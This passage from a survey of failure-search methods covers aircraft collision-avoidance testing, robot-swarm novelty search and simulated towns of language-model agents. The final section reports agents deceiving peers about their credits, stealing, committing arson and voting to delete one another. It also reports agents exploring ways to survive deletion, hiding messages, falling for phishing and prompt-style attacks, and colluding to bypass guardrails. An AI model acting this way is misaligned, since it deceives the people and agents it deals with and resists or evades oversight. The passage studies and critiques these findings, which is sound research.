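where Q is the average total reward that followed from this seed in earlier iterations, N is the number of visits to this point, and n is the number of times the search has tried this seed here. The second term favours seeds with few tries, and the constant c (100 in these experiments) sets its weight. The search adds a new random seed at a point only while it has tried fewer than 0.5 × N^0.85 there, which allows about 25 seeds after 100 visits. When it reaches a point it has never visited, it plays random seeds to the end of the encounter and updates the averages along the branch. At the end it returns the best path it has seen, as a list of seeds.

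### Near-collisions with ACAS X

Lee and colleagues searched 100 two-aircraft encounters, with 2,000 iterations for each, and found near-collisions in 18. They also searched 100 three-aircraft encounters, with 1,000 iterations for each, and found near-collisions in 25. When they gave plain random sampling the same computing time as the tree search on the two-aircraft encounters, it found no near-collisions at any of the time limits they tried.

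The 18% is not an accident rate, because the searches were looking for failures and the encounters began from positions that were likely to lead to trouble. A later version of ACAS X had a near-collision in roughly 1.7 of every 10,000 encounters, across about six million generated at random. The 82 searches that found nothing may have had no near-collision to find, or they may have stopped too early. Comparing the 18 with the 25 doesn't show how much a third aircraft adds to the danger, because the three-aircraft encounters had half the iterations and an artificial starting layout, with the aircraft on a circle and all heading for its centre.

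Most of the near-collisions had several causes. In one, the aircraft were turning towards each other and crossed in altitude during a pilot's five-second delay, so the pilot began the recommended climb from below the other plane. Under the pilot model, this path has a probability density of 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸. The density can be used to rank paths within an encounter, but it is not the probability of the accident, because speeds and turn rates vary continuously and any exact path has a probability of zero. It is also unreliable for comparing encounters that differ in length or in the number of aircraft, since each additional random quantity changes the scale.

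### Running both systems on one encounter

An engineer deciding whether to replace TCAS needs to know where the new system is worse. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Differential Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*, ran two copies of the simulator side by side, one with ACAS X and one with TCAS, and gave both the same seeds. The reward for a whole path is

(R_E if ACAS X fails, otherwise −d₁) − (R_E if TCAS fails, otherwise −d₂) + the sum of all log p₁ and log p₂

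where the subscripts 1 and 2 stand for the ACAS X and TCAS simulations. The search therefore looks for probable encounters in which ACAS X brings the aircraft together and TCAS keeps them apart. Lee and colleagues searched 2,700 encounters and kept the ten best paths from each. One encounter took three hours on a single processor, so the whole experiment needed about 8,100 processor hours. They later swapped the roles and searched for failures of TCAS.

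| | ACAS X fails, TCAS does not | TCAS fails, ACAS X does not |
|---|---|---|
| Encounters searched | 2,700 | 2,700 |
| Paths kept | 27,000 | 27,000 |
| Paths with a near-collision | 28 | 39 |
| Encounters these paths came from | 10 | 22 |

Lee and colleagues emphasise the 39% increase from 28 paths to 39. Paths from the same encounter can be nearly identical, so comparing the encounters, 10 against 22, is more reliable. If the two systems were equally easy to make fail, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about one time in twenty. This is moderate evidence for ACAS X on its own, but it agrees with the random simulations, in which ACAS X had 17% to 54% fewer near-collisions than TCAS, depending on the set of encounters.

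Pairing makes the comparison fair because both systems start each encounter from the same positions and with the same pilot intentions. If each system flew its own 2,700 encounters, one might look worse because it happened to meet more aircraft in steep descents. Searching in both directions with the same number of iterations also avoids the bias that comes from evolving a list of orders against only one delivery system.

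The two simulations match exactly only until the systems give different advice. After that, the aircraft are in different positions, and the same seed can produce different turns. A near-collision with ACAS X might therefore be partly due to an unlucky later turn that the TCAS aircraft never made. A tester could check by restarting both simulations from the point where they diverged, with many fresh seeds, and counting how often each system fails.

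Some of the cases still point clearly to a weakness in the software. In one, both aircraft were changing altitude towards each other at more than 70 feet per second. ACAS X instructed them to level off, but they could not do so in time and crossed in altitude. It then strengthened the same instructions, which now brought the aircraft back towards each other. In the same encounter, TCAS gave no instructions and the aircraft passed safely. Lee and colleagues link such cases to ACAS X alerting later than TCAS, which is also one reason it gives fewer unnecessary alerts. They reported their findings to the developers, and the standards body RTCA accepted ACAS X as the successor to TCAS in September 2018.

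### How far to trust the probabilities

The main objection to the method is that it judges how likely a failure is by the model of disturbances, which may be wrong. In the three-step example, suppose that pilots really climb steeply in one step out of 2,000 rather than one in 100, and hold altitude correspondingly more often. The probability of path A then falls to about 0.0004, below that of path B, so the search should have returned the three gentle climbs.

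The ACAS X study had an error of this kind. Real systems warn pilots of nearby traffic well before telling them to manoeuvre, which makes a sudden swerve towards another plane less likely. The simulated pilots received no such warnings, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their model exaggerates the chance of these manoeuvres. The model also excluded some failures altogether. Its sensors had no noise and its pilots always obeyed eventually, so no search could find a near-collision caused by a noisy radar reading or a pilot who ignored the advice.

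One reply is that experts can correct the ranking afterwards, because each failure is a complete flight that they can replay and judge. Lee and colleagues reviewed the ACAS X failures from the paired search this way and considered all of them rare in practice. The developers already knew that a pilot who accelerates hard against the advice can cause a near-collision, so Lee and colleagues had also added a heavy penalty for such paths to that search's reward. This made the results more useful to the developers, but it also made the counts depend on what the developers wanted to see. Another team could compare its counts with these only if it used the same penalty, pilot model, starting positions and number of iterations.

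In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) tested the driving software of a commercial truck by adding errors to its estimate of a nearby vehicle's position. They treat their noise model as the most noise that a safety specification allows, rather than measuring the errors of a real sensor. Any sensor that meets the specification should then be at least as safe as the simulated one.

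That is a reasonable way to avoid guessing at probabilities, though it limits the size of the errors more than their pattern. At each moment, the model draws an independent error from a distribution centred on zero, but the collisions required errors biased to the left. Independent errors rarely stay biased in one direction for long, whereas a misaligned sensor could produce such a bias on every trip.

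### Sampling many failures instead of one

An engineer who fixes the single most likely failure still does not know what the next one is. Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, therefore try to draw samples from all the failures, each as often as its probability warrants:

p*(x | failure) ∝ 1[x causes a failure] · p(x)

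The bracket equals 1 if the disturbance path x causes a failure and 0 otherwise, and ∝ means "is proportional to". If A and B were the only failing paths in the three-step example, a perfect sampler would return A about 92% of the time and B about 8%, while adaptive stress testing would ideally return A every time.

Delecki and colleagues generate the disturbance paths with a diffusion model, a neural network that turns random noise into realistic data in small steps. In each round, the network generates paths, the simulator runs them, and the network trains again on those that came closest to failure. One test used a system that stops F-16 fighters from flying into the ground, with errors in six sensor readings over 200 steps. They first collected 1,000 failures by random simulation, then measured coverage, the share of those failures that had a generated failure close by. Coverage averaged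 0.98 for the diffusion model and 0.002 for adaptive stress testing across five random seeds.

The gap exists partly because adaptive stress testing was not designed to cover every failure. Coverage is a fair way to compare samplers, but only where random simulation can supply the genuine failures to measure against. For a simulated lunar lander, that took two billion runs, or 520 days on one processor core. Coverage is therefore hardest to measure for rare failures, which are the reason these methods are needed. Samplers can also miss failures. *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025) describes a model for a road junction that missed collisions with vehicles from some of the approach roads because its data were unbalanced. The remedy was to train a separate model for each scenario.

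Warner and colleagues compared both methods with random sampling in a scenario where another vehicle cuts in ahead of the truck. Each method trained on 1,000 simulated drives before the test runs shown in this table.

| Method | Test runs | Runs ending in a collision | Average log-probability of the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 2,000 | 0% | no collisions |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% | −2,870 |
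| Diffusion model | 300 | 3.1% | −1,491 |

Each collision cost about 2 cents of computing to find with adaptive stress testing, compared with 52 cents with the diffusion model. But adaptive stress testing is meant to find likely failures, and its collisions were far less probable than the diffusion model's, as well as very similar to one another. The reward in this version penalised every run without a collision so heavily that causing one mattered far more than keeping the errors plausible. When Warner and colleagues reduced the penalty in preliminary tests, the errors became more probable, but the method found fewer collisions. They had limited computing time for tuning, so a better balance may exist.

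The diffusion model's 300 runs contained nine collisions. In four of them, the truck could not have braked hard enough to avoid the crash, so Warner and colleagues attribute only the other five to the planning software.

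## Looking for unforeseen behaviour in robot swarms

The search for near mid-air collisions worked because engineers could define one exactly. The searches for wasted driving and blocked rescues also needed a numerical target, and nobody can set one for a behaviour they have not imagined. This problem is common in robot swarms, which are groups of simple robots that coordinate without a central controller. Even the person who wrote the robots' rules often cannot predict what the group will do.

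Novelty search needs no target because it rewards a run for being different from earlier runs. In *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), Lehman and Stanley argue that scoring progress towards a goal can mislead a search. For instance, a robot scored on its distance to a maze's exit can get stuck in a dead end near it. They found that searching for novelty alone did significantly better than searching for the goal on maze and two-legged walking tasks. Gomes, Urbano and Christensen applied the method to swarms in *Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search* (2013), but still wanted robots that performed a task. In *Discovery and Exploration of Novel Swarm Behaviors given Limited Robot Capabilities* (2016), Brown, Turner and colleagues dropped the task and used novelty search only to find out what a swarm can do.

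### Scoring a run by its distance from earlier runs

After each run, the computer summarises the swarm's behaviour as a list of numbers called features, such as the robots' average speed and how widely they are spread. The list places the run at a point in a space with one dimension per feature, and an archive stores the points of earlier runs. The novelty of a new run b is its average distance from its k nearest neighbours in the archive, β₁ to βₖ:

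Novelty(b) = (1/k) × [dist(b, β₁) + dist(b, β₂) + … + dist(b, βₖ)]

Suppose k is 3 and the nearest archived runs are at distances of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7. The novelty is then 1.2/3 = 0.4. If another run at a distance of 0.1 is added to the archive, the three nearest distances become 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and the same behaviour scores 0.2. The search is therefore less likely to pursue behaviours that have appeared often. The rest of the search works like the evolutionary searches for rescue robots, except that the most novel candidates become parents.

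### What robots with one bit of information can do together

Brown and colleagues simulated 30 identical robots, each with two wheels, no memory and one sensor that detects only whether another robot is straight ahead. A controller therefore consists of four numbers, the speeds of the left and right wheels when the sensor detects a robot and when it doesn't. The robots moved in a walled square 50 robot diameters across, with no friction.

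The search used five features, averaged over the last 100 time steps. Average speed is one, and scatter is another:

scatter = (1 / R²N) × Σ |xᵢ − μ|²

Here xᵢ is the position of robot i, μ is the centre of the swarm, N is the number of robots and R is the distance from the middle of the arena to a corner. Radial variance measures how much the robots' distances from the swarm's centre differ, so it is zero when they form a perfect circle. Angular momentum and group rotation both measure how strongly the robots circle the centre, but angular momentum gives more weight to robots farther out.

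The search ran for 100 generations of 100 controllers, computed novelty from the 15 nearest neighbours, and left 8,020 runs in the archive. Brown and colleagues compressed the five features to two dimensions, grouped the runs into clusters and watched a representative run from each. They identified five collective behaviours. In cyclic pursuit, the robots form an evenly spaced, revolving circle. In milling, they chase one another round, as ants and fish do, without forming such a circle. In the other three, they gather in a cluster, disperse, or slide along the walls. In a sixth group, each robot only drove in its own circle. Earlier research had found cyclic pursuit and clustering in robots this simple, but the other three behaviours were new for them.

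The result depended on the clustering method as well as the search. A second method, applied to the same archive, mostly returned variations of cyclic pursuit and missed milling. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries between behaviours are subjective.

Wall following may also not be a group effect. A lone robot never detects another, so its wheel speeds never change and it drives in a circle. If the circle is too large for the arena, the robot will eventually slide along a wall. Running one robot with the same controller would show whether the behaviour requires a swarm.

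The search varies the robots' controllers, so this experiment suits someone designing a swarm. Someone testing a finished swarm would keep the controller fixed and let the search vary the scenario, such as the starting positions, the number of robots or the obstacles. The same novelty formula would work. Brown and colleagues leave the effects of arena shape and swarm size to future work.

### Learning which runs look alike

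Choosing features by hand requires some idea of which differences matter. *Leveraging Human Feedback to Evolve and Discover Novel Emergent Behaviors* (Mattson and Brown, 2023) instead trains a neural network to measure similarity, using both unlabelled runs and runs that a person has labelled by behaviour. The network turns a small picture of the robots' paths into five numbers. This kind of training takes three runs at a time, two with the same label and one with a different label, and adjusts the network until the matching pair is closer together than the mismatched pair. The person labelling the runs doesn't need to know in advance which behaviours are possible.

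In *Exploring Behavior Discovery Methods for Heterogeneous Swarms of Limited-Capability Robots*, Mattson, Clark and Brown (2023) later tested the learned measure on swarms that mix two types of robot. They simulated 24 one-bit robots, some with one controller and the rest with another, which allows about 189 billion combinations. Each search tried 5,000 of these and returned 20 representative runs, and they counted the distinct behaviours among them. They compared the learned measure with the five handmade features and with ResNet18, a standard network trained to classify images. As a baseline, they replaced novelty search with 5,000 random combinations, grouped in the same way. The table gives average counts over three seeds, with standard errors between 0.3 and 1.5.

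| Measure of similarity | Novelty search, types ignored | Random, types ignored | Novelty search, types separated | Random, types separated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handmade features | 7.7 | 6.3 | 8.3 | 6.0 |
| Learned from labels | 7.0 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 8.0 |
| ResNet18 | 4.7 | 8.7 | 4.3 | 7.0 |

With the handmade features, novelty search found more behaviours than random sampling. With ResNet18 it found far fewer, because it kept collecting runs that had very different network features but looked like aimless driving to a person. When robot types were ignored, 72% of the representatives from the ResNet18 search showed no collective behaviour, compared with 27% from random sampling. The learned measure had no clear advantage over the handmade features here, possibly because its training runs contained only one type of robot.

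The most productive method showed a person the three most novel runs after each of 50 generations, and the person saved any that looked interesting and new. This found 16.7 behaviours on average, nearly twice as many as the best automatic search. The comparison is uneven because the person saw 150 runs, while the automatic searches returned only 20. A person who looked at 150 random runs saved about 12 behaviours, so novelty search still helped, although it simulated 5,000 runs to pick its 150.

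Across all the experiments, Mattson and colleagues counted 23 behaviours, including a line of robots chasing others and a ring of robots enclosing a group that was trying to disperse. They labelled the behaviours themselves, so other people might have counted more or fewer in the same runs.

### Using a vision-language model to judge novelty

Kumar, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models*, measured similarity using CLIP, a model trained on internet images and captions to place matching images and texts close together. It had no training specific to swarms. They applied it to artificial life, the study of lifelike behaviour in simulations. In one of their simulations, Boids, bird-like objects steer according to their neighbours. Another, Lenia, is a continuous version of the Game of Life, in which simple rules for neighbouring cells produce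 moving patterns.

To find a varied set of simulations, the method uses CLIP to compare images of their final states. It scores each simulation by its similarity to the closest match in the set, then searches for the set with the lowest average score. Suppose simulations A, B and C have similarities of 0.9 (A and B), 0.4 (A and C) and 0.5 (B and C). Their scores are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5, an average of 0.77. Replacing B with D, which has a similarity of 0.3 to A and 0.5 to C, lowers the average to 0.47, so the search selects the new set. In Boids, this search rediscovered flocking and found snaking, grouping and circling.

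A related score compares each frame of a simulation with earlier frames, so a simulation scores well if it keeps producing new pictures. Kumar and colleagues scored all 262,144 rules in a family that includes the Game of Life. The Game of Life ranked in the top 5%, but this is weak evidence that the score matches human judgement, since the top 5% contains about 13,000 rules.

Researchers can also use CLIP to measure how a behaviour depends on group size. In a simulation of interacting particles, Kumar and colleagues searched for patterns that matched the words "a caterpillar" and found them only when the simulation had at least 1,000 particles.

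These results seem to conflict with the failure of ResNet18, another general-purpose image model, on mixed swarms. CLIP may simply be the better model, but the two groups also measured success differently. Mattson and colleagues counted distinct behaviours, while Kumar and colleagues compared image models by looking at the pictures, and judged CLIP slightly better than another image model and much better than raw pixels. Kumar and colleagues did not report how many distinct behaviours random sampling would have found. Their variety search uses only a still image, so it cannot reliably tell a moving flock from a stationary one, and they suggest video models as an improvement.

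More recent work extends the approach in simulation. *Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses a model to propose new targets as a Lenia simulation evolves, so that people don't have to write each one. *Semantic analysis of behavior in a DNA-functionalized molecular swarm* (2026) applies CLIP to simulated swarms of microscopic filaments and relates the behaviours CLIP identifies to temperature.

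### How the features limit what a search can find

A search cannot reward a difference that its features do not record. For instance, if half of a swarm circles clockwise and the other half anticlockwise, the two halves cancel out and Brown's measure of group rotation is zero, the same as for robots standing still. Gomes and Christensen (2013), in *Generic Behaviour Similarity Measures for Evolutionary Swarm Robotics*, point out that any workable set of features must merge many different behaviours. Merging too many can keep the search from finding some of them, and choosing which to merge adds human bias.

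Jesus and Kuckling (2026), in *How Swarms Differ*, tested four published feature sets on six known behaviours, with 50 runs of each in three settings. They expected two versions of flocking to look very similar, and gathering and dispersing to look different. But with one feature set and cosine similarity, a common measure, gathering and dispersing scored as more similar (0.86) than the two versions of flocking (0.83). With a measure designed for swarms, the same features clearly separated flocking from gathering. A report of a novelty search therefore has to state the distance formula as well as the features.

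They also trained a classifier on each feature set to identify the behaviour. The best was right 49% of the time on new data, compared with about 17% for guessing. Some of the errors probably occurred because each sample covered only half a second of movement, and a swarm that has just started to gather can look much like one that has just started to disperse.

Counts of distinct behaviours are comparable only if the searches use the same features, distance formula, number of runs and number of representatives, and the same people label the results. The 23 behaviours found in mixed swarms and the five found by Brown came from searches that differ on nearly all of these points, so the gap does not show how much a second type of robot adds. The same features can also give different results in another setting. Brown's five features revealed dispersal in a swarm of 30, but not in any of three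 searches with eight simulated robots in a smaller arena.

### From the simulator to eight real robots

The eight-robot searches were part of a physical test in *Discovery and Deployment of Emergent Robot Swarm Behaviors via Representation Learning* (Mattson, Raveendra and colleagues, 2025), which ran discovered controllers on wheeled robots that cost about $80 each. The paper compared the handmade features with a network trained on 6,000 simulated videos without human labels. The network learned to place altered copies of the same video close together and different videos far apart. Searches with this network found an average of 2.6 distinct behaviours among ten representatives, compared with 1.6 for the handmade features and 2.0 for a measure of the earlier, human-labelled kind. The ranking is tentative because there were only three searches per method.

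Before searching, Mattson and colleagues adjusted the robots and the simulator. The original infrared sensor missed other robots half the time at 25 cm, so they fitted a laser sensor with a range of 2 metres. They also added bumpers. In the simulator, they capped speed at 9 cm per second, below the robots' maximum of 20, because faster robots passed one another before they could react. They also staged collisions between real robots and raised the simulated friction until the simulated collisions looked like the real ones.

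They then ran every controller that had produced a collective behaviour in simulation, and repeated the experiment with controllers from a simulator that lacked most of these adjustments.

| | Adjusted simulator | Default simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Controllers tested on robots | 30 | 18 |
| Worked at the first attempt | 20 (67%) | 4 (22%) |
| Worked within three attempts | 27 (90%) | 5 (28%) |

The groups are not quite equivalent, because half of the 30 controllers from the adjusted simulator came from searches with handmade features, while all 18 in the other group came from searches with the trained network. The 15 from the adjusted simulator that were found with the trained network all worked within three attempts, so the adjustments made a large difference. However, the researchers judged success by watching whether the swarm as a whole did the right thing.

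The default simulator also produced wall following and milling, two of the three behaviours that Brown's search had added to the list for one-bit robots. Neither worked on the real robots. Friction stopped the robots from sliding along walls, and when they tried to mill, they collided head-on and got stuck. Mattson and colleagues conclude that both behaviours were artefacts of the simulator. This is convincing for these robots, but milling might still be possible for robots that can slip past each other.

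The adjusted simulator could instead miss behaviours that real robots can produce. It deliberately makes simulated robots slightly less capable than real ones, so that whatever works in simulation is likely to work in the arena. This suits a designer who wants usable behaviours, but the missed behaviours are a greater concern for a safety tester, and running only the controllers that succeeded in simulation would not reveal them.

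## Simulated societies of language-model agents

The searches for new swarm behaviour relied on thousands of short runs, but groups of language-model agents are slower and more expensive to run. A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text how to produce more, and an agent is a language model that can also call software tools, for example to send a message or make a payment. To study group behaviour in these agents, testers either build an open-ended town and watch it for days or set a narrow game and repeat it many times. Group behaviour also occurs outside these experiments. The evaluation organisation METR reported in August 2026 that agents in an OpenAI evaluation that July had coordinated in ways that OpenAI had not designed the test to evoke.

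### Ten agents in a town

In May 2026, Emergence AI, a New York startup, released results from a simulated town called Emergence World. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes five copies of the town, each with ten agents and a planned run of 15 days. In four copies, a single model controlled all ten agents. The fifth mixed three Gemini agents, three Grok agents, two Claude agents and two GPT-5-mini agents. The agents had the same names, roles and starting conditions in every copy. They could visit more than 40 places, read real news and use over 120 tools, many of which worked only in a particular building.

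Each agent's energy falls constantly, and an agent dies if its energy reaches zero. Recharging costs compute credits, the town's currency. An agent starts with three credits and can earn more by presenting its recent achievements to the others, who vote on who deserves a grant. It can also steal up to ten credits at a time. Agents can propose laws, new tools or the removal of another agent. A proposal passes with 70% in favour, which in a town of ten means the proposer and six others. A separate program then carries out the decision, so a vote can delete an agent permanently.

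The crime totals in this table come from Emergence AI's *EMERGENCE WORLD*, the company's own post, and the other figures from Akkil and colleagues.

| World | Crimes | Agents alive at the end | Articles added to the constitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 | 32 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 | 12 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed | 352 | 3 | 15 |

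The Claude agents cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% of them in favour. Akkil and colleagues treat approval above 85% as rubber-stamping, so by that standard the Claude town, the most orderly, had little real debate. In the Grok town, an agent called Blackbox punched another called Anchor on the first day, and Anchor immediately hit back. A little over an hour later, a third agent, Flora, stole Anchor's credits. All ten Grok agents were dead after about four days. The GPT-5-mini agents committed almost no crimes but neglected the actions they needed to survive, and all died within seven days. In the mixed town, an agent called Mira cast the deciding vote for its own removal.

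Akkil and colleagues list only two ways for an agent to die, running out of energy and losing a vote. Theft may have contributed to the Grok agents' deaths, since an agent that has lost its credits cannot recharge. Some press accounts instead blame violence. Avaz's *Užasavajuća simulacija otkrila pravu istinu*, for instance, describes a collapse into violence and revenge.

### How the crimes were counted

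These totals count each successful punch, theft or arson as a crime. Under this definition, the press figures mostly agree with the company's. Verdict reports 111 arsons and 507 physical conflicts in the Gemini town, 618 in total. The other 65 crimes in the company's total are presumably thefts. Avaz divides the Grok town's 183 crimes into 71 thefts, 6 arsons and 106 assaults.

The crime total for the mixed town is less certain. The company's post gives 352 crimes, while the paper attributes only 237 violations to the ten agents, about a third fewer, and neither explains the difference. Either total is higher than the GPT-5-mini town's and lower than the Gemini town's. The paper also attributes 28 arsons to Flora in one place and 56 in another. It counts three violations by a Claude agent called Kade, but one was intimidation, which its definition of a crime excludes.

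Totals also make towns that die early look less crime-ridden. The Gemini agents committed nearly four times as many crimes as the Grok agents, but over 15 days rather than about four, and both towns averaged roughly 46 crimes a day. Akkil and colleagues also report similar crime rates per action, 5.3% for Gemini and 4.6% for Grok.

Counting violations more broadly changes the towns' ranking. Akkil and colleagues used another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to flag apparent violations, including lies and failed attempts, in all 70,489 logged actions. It flagged 1,018 actions in the Gemini town, 600 in the mixed town, 414 in the Grok town, 29 in the Claude town and 23 in the GPT-5-mini town. The Claude town, which had no crimes under the narrower definition, had more flagged actions than the GPT-5-mini town, which had two crimes.

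All 29 flags in the Claude town were for deception. In a typical case, an agent told several others that it had no credits and would shut down, while the payment records showed that it had some. Akkil and colleagues confirmed 18 false claims of this kind. The other 11 flags came from two experiments in which agents deliberately spread false claims to test the others. A lie told to five agents counts as five flags, so the 29 flags represent only about six episodes.

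The Claude town had the most confirmed deception in total, as Akkil and colleagues note, but the Grok town's daily rate was similar. The Grok town had four confirmed cases in its four days, or about one a day, compared with 1.2 a day in the Claude town. Checking the flags was worthwhile, because only 12 of the 28 deception flags in the mixed town were confirmed, and some of the rejected ones were for true reports of another agent's crimes.

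### What the agents were told to do

Behaviour is emergent only if nobody specified it, and the published prompts make it doubtful that individual crimes were emergent. Every agent has a need called influence, and its instructions list punching and intimidating others among the ways to replenish it, though they also say that physical violence is criminal. The same instructions tell the agent to favour action over talk. The arson tool's description calls arson an extreme criminal act, to be used "only if your character is driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos".

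Some roles go further. Anchor, the town's conflict mediator, is instructed to "manufacture productive conflict" and to use physical confrontations. Blackbox's instructions include "Take what you can". These two agents had the first fight in the Grok town. Akkil and colleagues say they included the criminal tools to create moral dilemmas. That is a reasonable aim, but a dilemma with an incentive to misbehave doesn't show how often agents would misbehave without one.

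The rules were also less clear than some accounts suggest. Akkil and colleagues write that every agent was explicitly told not to steal, use violence, commit arson, deceive or hoard, but elsewhere they classify deception as an action that breaks no explicit rule. The five original articles of the constitution do not forbid it either. A lie about credits in the Claude town may therefore have broken no rule that the agent had seen.

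Since all the models received the same instructions, the prompts alone cannot explain why the Claude town had no crimes and the Gemini town had hundreds. But the models may have interpreted the instructions differently. A model that reads "your character" as an invitation to act in a story might burn down a building that it would leave alone in a business application. Rerunning the towns with neutral roles, and without the line that rewards punching, would show how much of the crime depends on the wording.

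The pattern across agents is more plausibly emergent, because no prompt told the Grok agents to form chains of retaliation in which a punch led to a threat and then to a theft. A town with one language-model agent and nine scripted residents who never retaliate could serve as a null model. If the crime rate stayed the same, interaction between agents would explain little of the crime.

### Differences between models and between runs

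A model's ten agents talk to, rob and vote on one another, so they can't be counted as ten independent tests. One early punch can change the behaviour of the whole town. Each town is therefore a single test, and the published figures cover one run per condition. Emergence AI says it ran each configuration "several times" and that the numbers varied but the overall pattern for each model stayed the same.

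If that holds, it is better evidence than any of the crime totals. Suppose the company ran each of the four single-model towns three times, and each model's town ended the same way every time but differently from the other models' towns. If the model made no difference, the 12 endings would group by model like this by chance only once in 15,400 attempts. Survival is also easy to check, so Claude's ten survivors and Grok's none probably reflect a real difference between those models in this town.

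Smaller differences have much less support. A single run cannot show whether the gap between Gemini's 5.3% and Grok's 4.6% is larger than the gap between two runs of the same model. The company knew which model was in each town when it assigned labels such as "shared hallucination", and it has not reported the number of runs or how much their results varied. Akkil and colleagues therefore say that they are not ranking the models statistically. They also used cheaper models, so the results do not show how the companies' best systems compare.

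The experiment would be difficult to repeat exactly because the agents read live news and could search the internet, and the models ran at their suppliers' default settings, which normally allow random variation. Akkil and colleagues say that testers can switch off the live sources. That would make the towns more comparable, but testers would still need to run each model several times.

The company has a commercial interest in the outcome. It builds agent systems for businesses, according to Verdict, and its chief executive, Satya Nitta, uses the study to argue that language models need mathematically verified controls around them. In an interview with Mishra, *Emergence CEO Satya Nitta on making AI agents safe for enterprise use*, he presents combining models with such controls as the company's own "neuroformal" approach. The study never tested that approach, so it provides no evidence that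 the approach would have prevented the crimes. The company did release its prompts and logs, so others can check the counts.

### Changes in mixed company

Emergence AI's most ambitious claim is that agents behave differently when they share a simulated society with agents built on other models. Akkil and colleagues compare violations as a share of all actions.

| Model | Single-model town | Mixed town |
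|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0.04% |

Only the Grok difference is large. The three Grok agents committed 10 violations in 2,277 actions. At the rate in the Grok town, they would have committed about 105. The Gemini difference is small compared with the variation among the three Gemini agents in the mixed town, whose rates were 7.8%, 3.1% and 0.6%. The two GPT-5-mini agents committed five violations in total, too few to show a change.

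The Claude result attracted the most attention. Emergence AI writes that a safe agent can "learn" unsafe norms from its peers. Kade, one of the two Claude agents in this town, committed all three Claude violations against Flora, a Gemini agent that had burned down Kade's home twice and the library twice. On day 10, Kade threatened Flora and then stole from it twice.

This one episode of retaliation doesn't show that Kade had adopted its neighbours' norms. Nobody burned down Kade's home in the Claude town, so we don't know how Kade would have responded there. A tester could find out by adding an agent scripted to burn down Kade's home to a town of Claude agents. If Kade still retaliated, the provocation would be enough to explain the retaliation.

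Akkil and colleagues attribute the fall in Grok's violations to a "low-violation majority" in the mixed town. Elsewhere they describe the Claude agents in the same town as living among a "high-violation majority". The first description fits the data better, because Flora and Mira committed 91% of the violations. But Grok also controlled fewer characters in the mixed town, only Blackbox and two others. Gemini controlled Anchor and Flora, who were both in the early fights in the Grok town. A fairer test would compare the same three Grok characters in both towns.

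Even that would leave the cause open, because the neighbours also react. The Melting Pot tests in the next section avoid this problem by holding the partners fixed. Akkil told Shaastra that a hug tends to lead to more hugs within the next hour, and that crimes spread in the same way. This is plausible, but agents may also commit crimes close together because they are in the same place or all short of credits. Shuffling the times of the crimes within each place and day would give a null model in which crimes cluster only by place and day. Information measures like those in the later section on a guessing game could test more directly for influence between agents.

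The mixed town's crimes also levelled off late in the run. Akkil and colleagues suggest that the behaviour had become saturated or that the agents had developed some restraint. A simpler explanation, from the company's post, is that seven of the ten agents had died.

### Attacks on a schedule

The second experiment, Emergence World 2, deliberately put the agents under stress. It began on 29 June 2026, and the company released the results in mid-September. According to Qubit's *Több AI-ágenst összezártak egy szimulált városban, mire azok felgyújtották a bankot* (2026), there were eight towns with the same ten agent profiles. Seven towns used a single model each (Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3, Qwen 3.7 Max, DeepSeek v4 Pro and Mistral Medium 3.5), and the eighth used a mix. Angelo (2026), in *AI agents collude to bypass guardrails, a new study shows*, also gives eight.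 Barkley (2026), in *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment*, mentions only seven, probably leaving out the mixed town, and says the experiment lasted 16 days.

The agents again needed credits to recharge, and the simulation permanently deleted any agent that stayed at zero for 24 hours. After leaving the agents alone for the first few days, the researchers staged three attacks through the agents' mailboxes, notice board and meeting places:

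- On day 4 they sent phishing messages in three waves. The first two linked to a page that promised free credits and supplied code to run. The third put the code in the message itself, to reach agents that had not followed the links.
- On day 10 a forged notice from the town hall claimed that human lawmakers were organising to shut down leading AI projects, including the town and its residents.
- On day 13 a search tool appeared in five public places. It let any agent read the others' private diaries, and the researchers openly said that it came from a hack.

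Each attack tests something different. Phishing exploits the fact that a language model cannot sharply separate text it reads from instructions it should follow. The forged notice tests whether agents check a claim before acting on it. The search tool tests what agents do with access they recognise as illegitimate.

Qubit reports that agents stole from one another, burned down a building, invented a language and discussed how to contact people outside the simulation. Some recognised the phishing as fraud and still fell for it. Barkley adds that agents accepted false information without checking it, voted to "kill" another agent, and explored ways to survive deletion when they believed that humans might end the experiment. Barkley does not break these behaviours down by model or say how many agents took part, so the account shows that they can occur but not how common they are or which models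 are prone to them.

Scheduled attacks are more informative than simply watching a town because the tester knows when each attack occurred and can compare behaviour before and after it. The comparison is still weak if every town receives the same attacks in the same order, as seems to have happened here. Behaviour can also change late in a run without any attack. In the first experiment, the classifier flagged no actions in the Claude town during the first nine days, then 29 from day 10 to the end. A similar change in the second experiment would have looked like a response to the forged notice.

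A second set of towns without attacks would separate the two. A third set could receive a harmless notice from the town hall on day 10, to check whether the threat itself mattered or any unusual news would have had the same effect. Comparing the two published experiments cannot do this, because the company changed both the models and the events.

Barkley also reports that the researchers believe agents adapt as they interact. A new language or a new way of hiding messages is a change in behaviour, but it counts as adaptivity only if it protects the agents' performance. For example, a town that lost credits to the phishing would show adaptivity if it regained them faster than a town whose agents kept behaving as before.

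### A naming game with repeated runs

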